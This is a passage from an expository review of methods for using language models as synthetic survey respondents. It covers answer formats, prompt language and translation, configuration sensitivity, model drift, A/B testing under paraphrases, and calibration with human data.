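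A "don't know" option is of little use if the model never picks it. On a question about financial risk, Garzón and colleagues' synthetic respondents rarely or never said they didn't know, even when the persona contained about 175 of a real person's answers. Another question asked how much €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10% interest. With demographic labels alone, nearly every synthetic respondent gave the right answer, €2,420, while many real people made mistakes or didn't know. Respondents with the longer personas made more mistakes, including the common one of forgetting that interest earns interest, but still far fewer than real people. In surveys about values, a model may likewise report definite views for people who have never formed any.

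### Turning written answers into ratings

Semantic similarity rating tries to combine free text with a scale. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) developed it for market research in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. A synthetic consumer is shown a product and writes a short reply about how likely it is to buy the product. The researcher prepares five reference statements beforehand, one for each point on the scale, from a firm refusal to a definite yes. A separate embedding model converts the reply and the statements into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The program then measures how similar the reply is to each statement.

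All five similarities tend to be close together, even for statements with opposite meanings. The method therefore subtracts the lowest one before converting them to probabilities. In simplified form, if s(r) is the reply's similarity to the statement for rating r,

P(r) = (s(r) − lowest s) / Σ (s − lowest s)

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.78. Subtracting 0.70 from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, and dividing by their sum, 0.25, gives 0, 8, 20, 40 and 32%. Without the subtraction, each rating would get between 18 and 22%. Maier and colleagues average the result over six sets of statements to reduce the effect of any one wording.

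They tested the method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 American participants. They scored each distribution by one minus the largest gap between the human and synthetic running totals. (For the invented answers on religion, where the largest gap was 20 points, this score would be 0.80.) They also checked whether the synthetic consumers preferred the same products as people. For this they divided the correlation between human and synthetic average ratings by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. The results for GPT-4o were:

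| | Similarity of distributions | Share of attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a number directly | 0.26 | about 80% |
| Model writes a reply, then rates it | 0.72 | 85% |
| Semantic similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% |

When the prompt asked for a number, the model usually answered 3 and hardly ever 1 or 5, while most people answered 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues' new method corrected the shape of the distribution but improved the ranking of products much less. They report that the method reached 90% of human test–retest reliability, but the participants answered only once, so the benchmark is the agreement between two halves of the human sample. If the two halves correlated at 0.7, for example, 90% would mean a correlation of 0.63 between the model's ratings and people's.

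The realistic distributions are also weaker evidence than they look, because the formula itself produces some of the spread. If 300 synthetic consumers all wrote the reply in the example above, the survey results would still show 20% choosing 3 and 32% choosing 5. A realistic distribution can also be a poor guide to which products people want. When Maier and colleagues removed all demographics from Gemini's prompts, the similarity of its distributions to human ones rose to 0.91, but the share of attainable correlation fell from 92% to 50%.

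Some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products, and the rest work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy. Both companies could profit from cheaper consumer research. The researchers also adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys they used for the test, and they acknowledge that the statements may not work as well elsewhere. They got good results on the one other question they tried, which asked how relevant the product was. But buying toothpaste is very different from judging abortion or immigration, and online reviews probably give a model far more information about toothpaste.

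In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tested the conversion from text to rating separately. On 69 short texts from eight subject areas, semantic similarity gave the expected rating 65 to 77% of the time, depending on the setup, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o gave it 87% and 83% of the time when they rated the texts directly. GPT-4o's ratings of text written by Claude had nearly the same narrow range of errors as Claude's own, so using a different model as the grader made little difference. This counts against the argument for semantic similarity, which is that a model shouldn't grade its own answers.

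The method's results also depend on how the reference statements are worded. In a pilot with 17 texts, statements in everyday language did 29 percentage points better than formal ones, a difference of five texts. The main test had similar problems, with accuracy ranging from 33% in one subject area to 90% in another. Anyone using the method for value data would need to write statements for each question and try several versions. The best check would use real respondents who had given both a written answer and a rating.

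### Layout, and which formats withstand it

Small formatting details, such as spacing and the separators between parts of a prompt, can affect a language model's answers. Röttger and colleagues cite an early paper on this problem, Sclar, Choi and colleagues' *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024). Ahnert and colleagues provide more useful evidence for synthetic respondents. They tested larger layout changes on later models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families.

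Their personas described respondents to American and German political surveys. Each question appeared in four layouts, with the options either lettered or written out in full, and in their original or reversed order. The table shows how often a synthetic respondent gave the same answer across the four layouts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| How the model answers | 7–8 billion parameters | 32–70 billion parameters |
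|---|---|---|
| Researcher reads the first token's probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Model picks one option, with all other output blocked | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Model writes its reasoning, then picks | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Model states a probability for every option | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Model answers freely, then classifies its answer | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Larger models answered more consistently in every format, but format mattered more than size. Answers read from a large model's first-token probabilities were less consistent than those from a much smaller model that picked an option. Free text was slightly more consistent than a restricted choice but took far more computing. Writing out the reasoning first did not help. For models with one to three billion parameters, agreement between a model's answers was poor in every format, at 0.34 or less.

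Overall, having the model state a probability for every option matched groups' answers best, though it wasn't the steadiest format for individuals. This fits the earlier finding that models can describe distributions they can't sample from. On the Pew questions, this format reduced the distance from the human answers by 0.016 compared with first-token probabilities, while picking one option increased it by 0.012. Its lower agreement in the table may be less serious than it looks. If Ahnert and colleagues counted only the most likely option, as they did when scoring individual answers, a change from 51% to 49% would count as a different answer even though the group's result would hardly change.

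Asking the model to state a distribution of answers currently has the best support for estimating what share of a group holds a view. For predictions about individuals, it is more suitable to restrict the model to the listed options or classify its free-text answers. This evidence covers changes to the labels and order of the options, but Ahnert and colleagues did not reword the questions. Röttger and colleagues compared formats under rewording, but only for two older models answering without personas.

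## The language of the prompt

A World Values Survey respondent in Ankara answers in Turkish. A researcher simulating her can write the whole prompt in English and say that she is Turkish, translate only the question, or translate the persona as well. Pew's twins answered in whichever language their human counterparts had used, which seems the natural choice. But a translation rewords the question far more than any paraphrase does, so it could change the answers without making them more like those of people in Turkey.

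### Naming a country or translating the question

In an early comparison, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one of Anthropic's assistant models 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. The model answered the questions as written, then again with an added line asking how someone from a particular country would respond. It also answered them in Russian, Chinese and Turkish with no country named.

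When the questions were asked without changes, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the prompt named a country, the answers became closest to those of people in that country. Translating the questions didn't have the same effect. When they were asked in Russian, the answers were still closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

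On one question, 57% of people in Turkey said the government should be able to stop public calls for violent protest. The model chose that option when asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, but chose the opposite and defended free speech when asked in Turkish. Language isn't the only difference between the prompts, because the model was asked to predict a Turkish person's answer in English but to give its own in Turkish. The Turkish translation is also inexact, since its first option is that people *should* be able to make such statements and its second is only that the government *can* prevent them.

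Naming a country could also change the answers too much. Without a country in the prompt, the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When the prompt named Russia, this rose to 73.9%, but only about 31% of Russians held that view.

### The same personas in English and Arabic

AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, kept the content of each persona the same and translated the whole prompt. They matched 303 Egyptian participants in the World Values Survey with Americans of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. Four models then answered 30 questions as each person, in both languages. The table shows how well the answers matched the real person's, with partial credit for near misses and 100 for a perfect match:

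| | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

Prompting in Arabic improved the match with Egyptians in three of the four models, but by no more than 3.3 points. On average, the models matched Americans about 12 points better than they matched Egyptians, so the choice of language closed little of the gap.

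Even these gains may be overstated. AlKhamissi and colleagues scored only the cases in which the matched Egyptian and American respondents gave different answers. In those cases the American's answer is always wrong for the Egyptian, so anything that makes a model's answers less American, including random error, could raise the Egyptian score. When they included every case, GPT-3.5's gain from prompting in Arabic fell from 3.1 points to 0.8, and mT0-XXL's became a small loss.

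### Eleven languages

A much larger study, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), covered ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. It used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and all 24 from Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism. The models answered in eleven languages, each paired with one country. For each question or dimension, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' answers for the eleven countries and the real national averages:

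| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, "a Turkish person" (and so on) | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, "a Turkish person" (and so on) | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The last two rows give the model the same persona and differ only in language. English did better than the local language on both surveys, by a margin that varied by model. For GPT-4o on the World Values Survey, the difference was very small (0.47 compared with 0.48).

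On the World Values Survey questions, the answers varied about as much between prompt languages as between countries named in English prompts. On Hofstede's questions, they varied more between languages. But most of the variation between languages had little to do with actual differences between the countries.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also took each country separately and correlated the answers across 23 questions. These results are for prompts that named no country:

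| People in | Asked in their own language | Asked in English | Best match among the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.33 (Arabic) |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.25 (Hindi) |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.37 (Hindi) |
| China | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.42 (Hindi) |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.41 (Hindi) |
| Germany | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 (Dutch) |

Asking the questions in Turkish made the answers more like those of people in Turkey, but asking them in Arabic or Hindi worked at least as well. Turks, Egyptians and Iranians hold fairly similar values, which might explain the Arabic result. It is harder to explain why asking in Hindi matched Russians' answers better than asking in Russian. With only 23 questions, small differences in this table mean little, but a country's own language gave the best match for only three of the eleven countries.

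When the prompt was in Turkish, the answers still correlated at 0.69 with those of Americans. Adding "a Turkish person" to the Turkish prompt raised the correlation with people in Turkey to 0.43 but lowered the correlation with Americans only slightly, to 0.66. On this measure, using the local language with the same persona sometimes helped. Chinese personas matched people in China better in Chinese than in English (0.53 versus 0.43), and Indian personas did better in Hindi (0.33 versus 0.20), but Egyptian personas did worse in Arabic (0.41 versus 0.48).

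Newer models still respond strongly to a country's name, even when the question is in the local language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 13 pairs of languages and countries. Adding the country often changed the answers substantially but did not always bring them closer to human answers. Three of the four models did best when asked to predict how people in that country would answer, much as Durmus and colleagues had done.

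### Translating the persona or the question

Each of these studies either translated the persona and the question together or had no persona. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) translated them separately. Its model, JEV, returns a probability for each answer option instead of producing text. JEV answered Hofstede's 24 questions as 12 Saudi personas and 12 American personas matched by age and gender.

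For each pair, Asseri and Asseri subtracted the American persona's scores on the six dimensions from the Saudi persona's. If d is the average of these differences and h is the published difference between the two countries, the share of the national difference that the model reproduces is

share = (d · h) / |h|²

A share of 100% means that the model moved the full distance in the published direction. The results were:

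| | Question in English | Question in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and instructions in English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Persona and instructions in Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Translating the question lowered the share by 29.5 percentage points on average, while translating the persona and instructions lowered it by 3.9, which is within the margin of error. In a related version of the test, the Saudi and American personas differed in English by 0.54 points on a five-point scale on a statement about never breaking an organisation's rules, and by 0.30 points on one about avoiding having two bosses. Both differences disappeared in Arabic.

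Answers can be inaccurate even when the share is high, because the formula ignores movement in other directions. In all four conditions, the model's full set of differences differed from the published set by 60 to 74% of the published set's size. The published scores also come from different periods and unmatched samples, so the smaller Arabic difference might be closer to the truth.

Prompting JEV in Arabic without a persona did not make it answer like a Saudi. On a scale where its American personas are at 0 and its Saudi personas are at 1, its answers were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. Asseri and Asseri studied one model, trained mainly on English, and used one Arabic translation, so they can't tell whether the drop came from Arabic itself or from the translation's wording.

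### Languages with little training text

Comparing two models in the Egyptian study suggests how much the training text matters. Llama 2 was trained mainly on English text, and AceGPT is the same model trained further on Arabic and English. Arabic prompts lowered Llama 2's match with Egyptians by 3.3 points and raised AceGPT's by 3.3. The extra training also weakened the match with Americans. With English prompts, AceGPT's match was about 9 points lower than Llama 2's.

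Even then, the prompts used Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, which Egyptians don't speak in daily life. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect the Egyptian dialect to work better if a model has been trained on enough of it.

Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu that covered 64 countries and eight prompt languages. The seven models tested did worst on Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh, where people mostly use non-Latin scripts that are scarce in the training text. Matching the prompt to the country's language helped only modestly. Eight languages can't cover all 64 countries, so some of the poor results may reflect the models' limited information about a country, regardless of the prompt language.

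A model may also fail to answer. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, the original GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 91% of prompts in English and 36% in Farsi, although most of the other models answered nearly everything in both. All eleven languages in the study have more than 20 million speakers, so a researcher working in a smaller language like Quechua would have to guess whether translation helps or harms. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) could not separate the effects of language and country in Nigeria because the local survey language is English.

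### What survey translators check

Translation can change a question's meaning in human surveys too. The World Values Survey asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté translate the official German version back as "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships", and the Arabic one as having sex outside marriage. A German and an American with the same attitude might well give different answers.

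Survey researchers call the property they want measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same attitude tend to give the same answer in every language. They usually test it with several questions about one attitude. For each question they write

y = τ + λη + ε

where y is the answer, η is the person's attitude, λ is how strongly the question responds to that attitude, τ is the answer expected when η is zero, and ε is error. If λ is the same in both languages, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age. To compare national averages, they also need τ to be the same. Suppose the German wording lowers τ by one point on the ten-point scale. Germans would then look a point stricter than Americans with identical views. One question alone can't reveal this, because a lower τ looks the same as a stricter attitude.

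A synthetic version of the test has the advantage that a researcher can put both translations to the same persona, whereas most people can answer comfortably in only one of the languages. Persona and question should be translated separately, as Asseri and Asseri did. The questions also need several independent translations, to show whether answers to two Arabic versions differ as much as answers in Arabic and English do. It would also help to translate the Arabic questions literally back into English and ask those versions too. If the answers match the Arabic ones, the wording caused the change.

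The test also needs answers that vary between personas for reasons other than chance. If every persona gives the same answer, λ can't be estimated. Synthetic answers that are too strongly correlated can make a set of questions look like a better measure of one attitude than it is.

A questionnaire that passes the invariance test with people may not pass it with a model. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined how well moral values predicted models' decisions on dilemmas in several languages and found little evidence of a structure common to all the languages. Different people had annotated the dilemmas in each language, so the result is a warning sign, not a full test of invariance.

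### Cultural signal or noise

A language effect is arguably useful. People in Turkey write much of the Turkish text a model learns from, while foreigners write much of the English text about Turks. An English prompt that names the country may therefore elicit an outsider's view, as demographic labels can. The real respondent also read the question in Turkish. If Arabic readers judge sex outside marriage more harshly than English readers judge casual sex, a faithful simulation should reproduce that difference.

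But a model may understand Turkish less well, or a translator may have chosen a stronger word, and either could shift the answers for reasons unrelated to Turkish opinion. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté take no position on whether variation between languages is desirable. Their results look more like noise to me, or at best a vague signal, because so many other languages matched a population as well as its own language did.

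The pattern across questions can help distinguish a change in the simulated person from a fault in the translation. If Turkish makes the model simulate a more typically Turkish person, η changes, and the answers to all the questions about an attitude should move together towards those of people in Turkey, and by more than they would in Hindi. If the answers to only one or two questions move, as with the rules and the two bosses, a translation fault is more likely.

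Countries that run one survey in two languages would provide a stricter test. A researcher could give the same Swiss personas the questions in German and in French, then compare the change in the model's answers with the real difference between German- and French-speaking Swiss of the same age, education and religion. If the two match in direction on most questions, and still do with a second translation, the model's answers reflect information about the people who speak each language.

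## How much the choices together can change a result

Anyone running a synthetic survey has to choose a model, temperature, persona, question order, wording, answer format and language. Most experiments vary only one or two of these. When researchers vary several together, the errors might partly cancel, or a wording that causes no error in one model might cause large errors in another.

### One correlation, 252 ways

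*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) combined four choices that nearly every such study has to make. It tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini, four of them at low and high reasoning effort and the other five at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The personas left out demographics, gave only age and gender, or gave a longer list that included country, education, ethnicity, income and politics. The models answered all the questions in one prompt, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time. That makes (4 × 2 + 5 × 4) × 3 × 3 = 252 defensible configurations.

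The human data came from 85 people who completed two short psychological questionnaires. One uses six statements to measure belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve. The other measures gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans, scored as the difference between the two ratings. The two scores correlated at 0.26 in the human data. Synthetic estimates of this correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

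The most accurate estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, with the longer persona and one question at a time. These are the results when only the temperature changes:

| Temperature | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

No trend here would help predict the result at 0.8. Some of the variation must be chance, since a correlation based on 85 people has a standard error of about 0.11, but chance can't explain the full range. The 31 usable configurations at temperature zero, where repeated calls vary least, also produced correlations from −0.40 to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

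Cummins also checked how well each configuration ranked the participants and reproduced the spread of their scores. The synthetic scores correlated with participants' own scores at no more than 0.40 for belief in a just world and 0.22 for gut feelings, and some configurations produced negative correlations. The average Wasserstein distance from the human scores was 0.19 for belief in a just world, compared with 0.05 between two halves of the human sample.

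Configurations that did well on one measure often did badly on another. How well a configuration matched the spread of scores on one questionnaire was almost unrelated to how well it matched the spread on the other. Configurations that ranked people better on belief in a just world were slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the questionnaires. A researcher who adjusts the settings until the distributions look human therefore can't assume that the correlations have improved too.

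The study covers only two questionnaires, which Cummins chose arbitrarily, and its 85 participants are too few to estimate the true correlation precisely (the 95% confidence interval for the human correlation is 0.05 to 0.45). When Cummins repeatedly split the participants into halves and used one half to predict the other's correlation, the typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the synthetic samples. This is weak evidence that synthetic samples do worse than a very small human one. It is much stronger evidence that the configurations disagree with each other, because comparing them doesn't require knowing the true correlation.

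### Rerunning a published result

Cummins then applied the same approach to one of Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 experiments, in which the model filled in one missing answer using a real respondent's other answers. The rerun used 500 respondents and 66 configurations of four later models. For each pair of questions, Cummins calculated Cramér's V, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly the answers are associated, in both the human and synthetic data, and then correlated the two sets of values.

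For the original GPT-3 data, this correlation was 0.72. In the reruns it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Thirteen configurations gave no usable result, some because the model refused to guess a person's race, age or gender. Without those three questions, all 66 configurations gave usable results, and the range widened to 0.01–0.86. The same test could therefore show the method working very well or hardly at all, depending on the configuration.

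The correlation can be high if a model reproduces which links are strong and which are weak, even if it gets their size wrong. The original GPT-3 data were off in size by 0.05 on average, and the full reruns were all off by at least 0.08. This may be partly because GPT-3 was a base model, but the reruns also had fewer respondents, and in one configuration only six had a complete set of answers.

The best configuration in the rerun was GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with a narrative profile and all the available facts. In the two-questionnaire study, the same model, temperature and level of detail produced worse estimates than roughly three quarters of the configurations. A configuration's published success on one subject is therefore a poor reason to use it on another.

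### Reaching almost any result

Simmons and colleagues warned psychologists in 2011 that undisclosed choices in collecting and analysing data from human participants let a researcher present almost anything as significant. Synthetic respondents make this problem worse, because a researcher can try again in an afternoon for a few dollars, without recruiting new participants.

A researcher can end up with settings that favor her theory without being dishonest. Suppose she expects a positive correlation and gets −0.18. She suspects that the temperature is too high, lowers it to 1, gets 0.24 and stops there. If her theory had predicted a negative correlation, she would have had no reason to question the first result. In both cases she could report her final settings accurately, and readers would not know that other settings give a correlation of the opposite sign.

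Models also tend to produce effects that human studies don't find. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 156 published experiments by Cui and colleagues. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. A synthetic study that confirms a researcher's hypothesis is weak evidence if it would probably have done so even if the hypothesis were false.

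A specification curve shows how much these choices affect the result. The researcher runs every defensible configuration and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. Rows of marks underneath show which model, temperature and persona produced each estimate. A flat curve means the choices hardly matter, while a curve that crosses zero means even the direction of the result depends on them. The marks also show whether all the negative estimates come from one model.

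The average of many estimates can still be wrong. Cummins's estimates averaged 0.21, close to the human figure, but there is no general reason for the errors of nine models to cancel out. The average also depends on which estimates the researcher includes, so adding fifty more versions of one poor model would change it.

### The same prompt a few months later

Results can change even when the researcher changes nothing. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) showed this early on with GPT-3.5, then the default model in ChatGPT, by running the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. Its personas, which described participants in the American National Election Studies, rated groups such as Muslims or conservatives from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

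The June ratings differed from the April ones by about as much as random sampling would produce. OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, and the July ratings were noticeably less extreme:

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating

Ratings of 10 in April rose to 26.5 on average, while ratings of 90 fell to 86.5. Someone comparing the two surveys might have concluded that Americans had become much more tolerant over the summer.

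Bisbee and colleagues also found that writing the persona with "I am" instead of "You are" reduced the exaggerated hostility between political groups but increased the average error. As in Cummins's study, the better prompt depended on what the researcher wanted to measure.

Newer models still have this problem. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found substantial differences between models and severe sensitivity to wording. Pew's twins also gave very different pictures of the public when a second model answered for the same people.

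### What averaging over prompts can do

How much it helps to average the answers over several wordings depends on what the wordings do. Some wordings raise or lower every group's answers by the same amount, which doesn't affect comparisons between groups. Others move one group more than another, and these do. For comparisons between groups,

reliability = group variance / (group variance + group-by-prompt variance / number of prompts)

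The group variance measures how much the groups' averages differ across all wordings. The group-by-prompt variance measures how much those differences change with the wording. The formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement that separates sources of error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies the theory to language models, averaging over models as well as prompts, although it doesn't study surveys.

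In an invented example, the variance is 0.04 for groups and 0.06 for group-by-prompt. With one prompt, the reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06), or 0.40, so most of the apparent difference between groups comes from the choice of wording. With ten prompts, it is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.006), or 0.87. Each further gain takes more prompts, and reaching 0.95 would take 29.

Estimating the level of support for a policy is harder than estimating which group supports it more, because shifts common to all groups also count as error. If those shifts have a variance of 0.05, the reliability is 0.27 with one prompt and 0.78 with ten.

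Averaging over prompts reduces scatter but doesn't remove an error that all the prompts share, and such an error can even raise the calculated reliability. Suppose the true variance between groups is 0.01 and the model doubles every difference between groups under every wording, roughly as Grief-Albert and colleagues found assistant models do. Doubling the differences quadruples the variance to 0.04. This exaggeration alone raises the reliability with ten prompts from 0.63 to 0.87.

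### Comparing two options

Companies often use synthetic respondents to find out which of two products or messages people prefer. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) shows that the usual statistical tests give badly wrong results when the prompts vary. In its example, simulated shoppers are asked whether they would be interested in sneakers or boots, with many paraphrases of each request.

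The sign test, a standard method, counts how many personas lean each way and assumes they are independent. Under that assumption, 40 out of 50 personas preferring boots would be overwhelming evidence, since 50 independent people with no real preference would almost never split so unevenly. But the personas aren't independent, because they all answer the same paraphrases using the same model. If the boot requests happen to contain phrases that make the model say "yes", most of the personas will shift towards boots together, and the test will count that one wording effect as dozens of separate pieces of evidence.

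Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases about sneakers into two sets and tested whether the shopper personas preferred one set to the other. Both sets describe the same product, so a test at the usual 5% level should find a preference about 5% of the time. With 50 personas, the sign test found a preference in 31 to 72% of trials across nine models. A tenth model always answered "yes", so it never showed a preference. With ten personas the rate was never above 32%, so adding personas made the problem worse. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, another common method, has the same problem.

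Their alternative treats each paraphrase, not each persona, as one piece of evidence. For each pair of sneaker and boot requests, the researcher averages the difference in "yes" answers over all the personas. If there is no real preference, each of these differences is as likely to be positive as negative, so the program flips their signs at random many times and counts how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the original.

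Suppose sneakers lead by 6, 4, 5 and 3 percentage points in four pairs and trail by 1 point in a fifth, for an average lead of 3.4 points. Of the 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these five numbers, four give an average at least 3.4 points from zero. The p-value is therefore 4/32, or 12.5%, which is not significant, even if nearly every persona leaned towards sneakers.

This permutation test gave false alarms in 2 to 8% of trials on the same sneakers-against-sneakers comparison with 50 personas. It also shows that money is better spent on adding paraphrases than on asking the same one more often, which hardly helped. With 50 personas each giving 100 answers about each product, Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model showed a significant difference between sneakers and boots in 16% of trials with five paraphrases and 67% with twenty.

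The results with five paraphrases warrant some caution. With five pairs, the smallest p-value a complete count of the sign patterns can give is 2/32, or 6.25%, so a complete count needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level. Helm and Priebe nonetheless report significant results with five, perhaps because their program samples the patterns at random.

Different models can also give different results even when the test is valid. The results favored sneakers with the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and boots with the Qwen model of the same size. Helm and Priebe recommend repeating a study with several models and applying each conclusion only to the model that produced it. Their test covers variation in how the request is worded, so describing the shoppers differently could still change the result.

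### Making the variations routine

Randomising the order of options and questions is still worthwhile, even though averaging over orders has limits, and software now makes it easy. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a free program that can shuffle or reverse questions and options, change the labels, add typing errors, paraphrase questions and switch between answer formats.

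Results can depend on whether the model sees the questions together or separately, which few papers discuss. Kreutner and colleagues repeated Bisbee and colleagues' group ratings with ten models and collected about 10.8 million answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, putting all 16 questions in one prompt brought the answers about 8% closer to the human distributions than asking each one separately. It also took about an hour and a half of computing, versus nine and a half hours for asking them in sequence. But the smallest Gemma model did best with separate questions.

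They also report the share of each model's answers that stayed fully stable under each change. When the order of the answer options was reversed, that share was 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. These models are old, but the same check is easy to run on a new one.

A researcher can also use a program that runs hundreds of variations to find the one with the most convenient result, so it matters when the researcher chooses which variation to use. Cummins recommends preregistration, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. The plan should state what the sample is for, which configurations the researcher will run, which human data will serve as the benchmark and what counts as success.

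Preregistration works less well with synthetic respondents than with human participants. A researcher can easily run a whole synthetic survey in secret before registering a plan, which isn't possible with a survey of 2,000 people. A plan made in good faith may also specify a bad configuration. Someone who had preregistered GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 and followed the plan would have reported a correlation of −0.18.

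### Using human answers to choose or correct

If some human data are available, the researcher can use half to choose the best configuration and the other half to check it. When the sample is small, the best of many configurations mostly fits by chance. Cummins tried this check on both studies. With the two questionnaires, the chosen configuration had an error of only 0.003 on the first half of the participants. On the other half it estimated a correlation of −0.02, when the human figure was 0.36. In the rerun of the GPT-3 experiment, which had 500 respondents instead of 85, the agreement fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

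Statistical calibration uses the human answers to correct the estimate instead. The researcher asks a small group of people the actual question, generates synthetic answers for the same people, and measures the gap:

corrected estimate = λ × (average synthetic answer for everyone else) + average of (human answer − λ × synthetic answer) for the people surveyed

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the synthetic answers get. Suppose 60% of several thousand synthetic respondents support a policy. Of 100 human respondents, 45% support it, compared with 58% of their synthetic counterparts. The corrected estimate is 60 + (45 − 58), or 47%, when λ is 1, and the human sample's 45% when λ is 0.

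Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this with 100 human answers on each of three subjects: calorie intake, living standards compared with one's parents', and the Supreme Court. Four ways of producing synthetic answers had average errors of 35 to 86% of the true value before correction, and 3 to 5% after correction with λ chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

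Most of that accuracy came from the 100 people. The synthetic answers increased the effective sample size by at most 14%. The best method averaged 7%, equivalent to about seven extra respondents. With λ fixed at 1, adding the synthetic answers made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone.

The correlations in earlier studies explain why the gain is so small. If synthetic and human answers have a correlation of r across individuals, even unlimited synthetic answers can multiply the effective sample size by at most 1/(1 − r²). Gemini's matched respondents in Suchecki and Florès's study had a correlation of 0.28, which limits the gain to about 9%. Halving the number of people needed would require a correlation of 0.71.

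Hullman and colleagues point out that a model that matched people on earlier questions won't necessarily match them on the next one. Unlike the other remedies, calibration gives valid estimates even when the model is biased, provided its assumptions hold, including that the people surveyed represent the population. It also removes much of the temptation to try different configurations, because a worse one mainly makes the estimate less precise. But it corrects only the chosen estimate and leaves the bias in the individual synthetic answers unchanged.

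Calibration also requires human answers to the question being studied. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) bases the decision to trust, correct or abandon a synthetic panel on these answers. A researcher without them can only run checks that use the model alone.

### What to publish

A study needs to report its full prompt because otherwise nobody else can test whether the result depends on the wording, though reporting it doesn't make the result more accurate. The study also needs to report the exact model version, the settings, the dates, and the number of refused or unusable answers, since dropping those answers can change the sample. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), which concerns simulations of interacting agents, asks researchers to list which choices they varied, which results held, which changed, and what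 they didn't check. It argues that a study meant to guide policy needs a stricter check than an exploratory one.

Even a complete description may not let anyone repeat the study if the company changes or withdraws the model. Publishing the raw answers at least lets others reanalyse them, and researchers can still run a model with downloadable parameters years later.

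## Whether synthetic answers can count as evidence of people's values

A synthetic survey might put support for legal euthanasia among Brazilian Catholics at 60%. Whether anyone should treat that number as value data, meaning evidence of what those people think is right, depends partly on whether a different prompt would have given a different number. The argument against relying on it has three steps:

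1. Evidence of a value should survive changes that have nothing to do with that value.
2. Synthetic answers often don't survive such changes.
3. A single synthetic result is therefore weak evidence of anyone's values.

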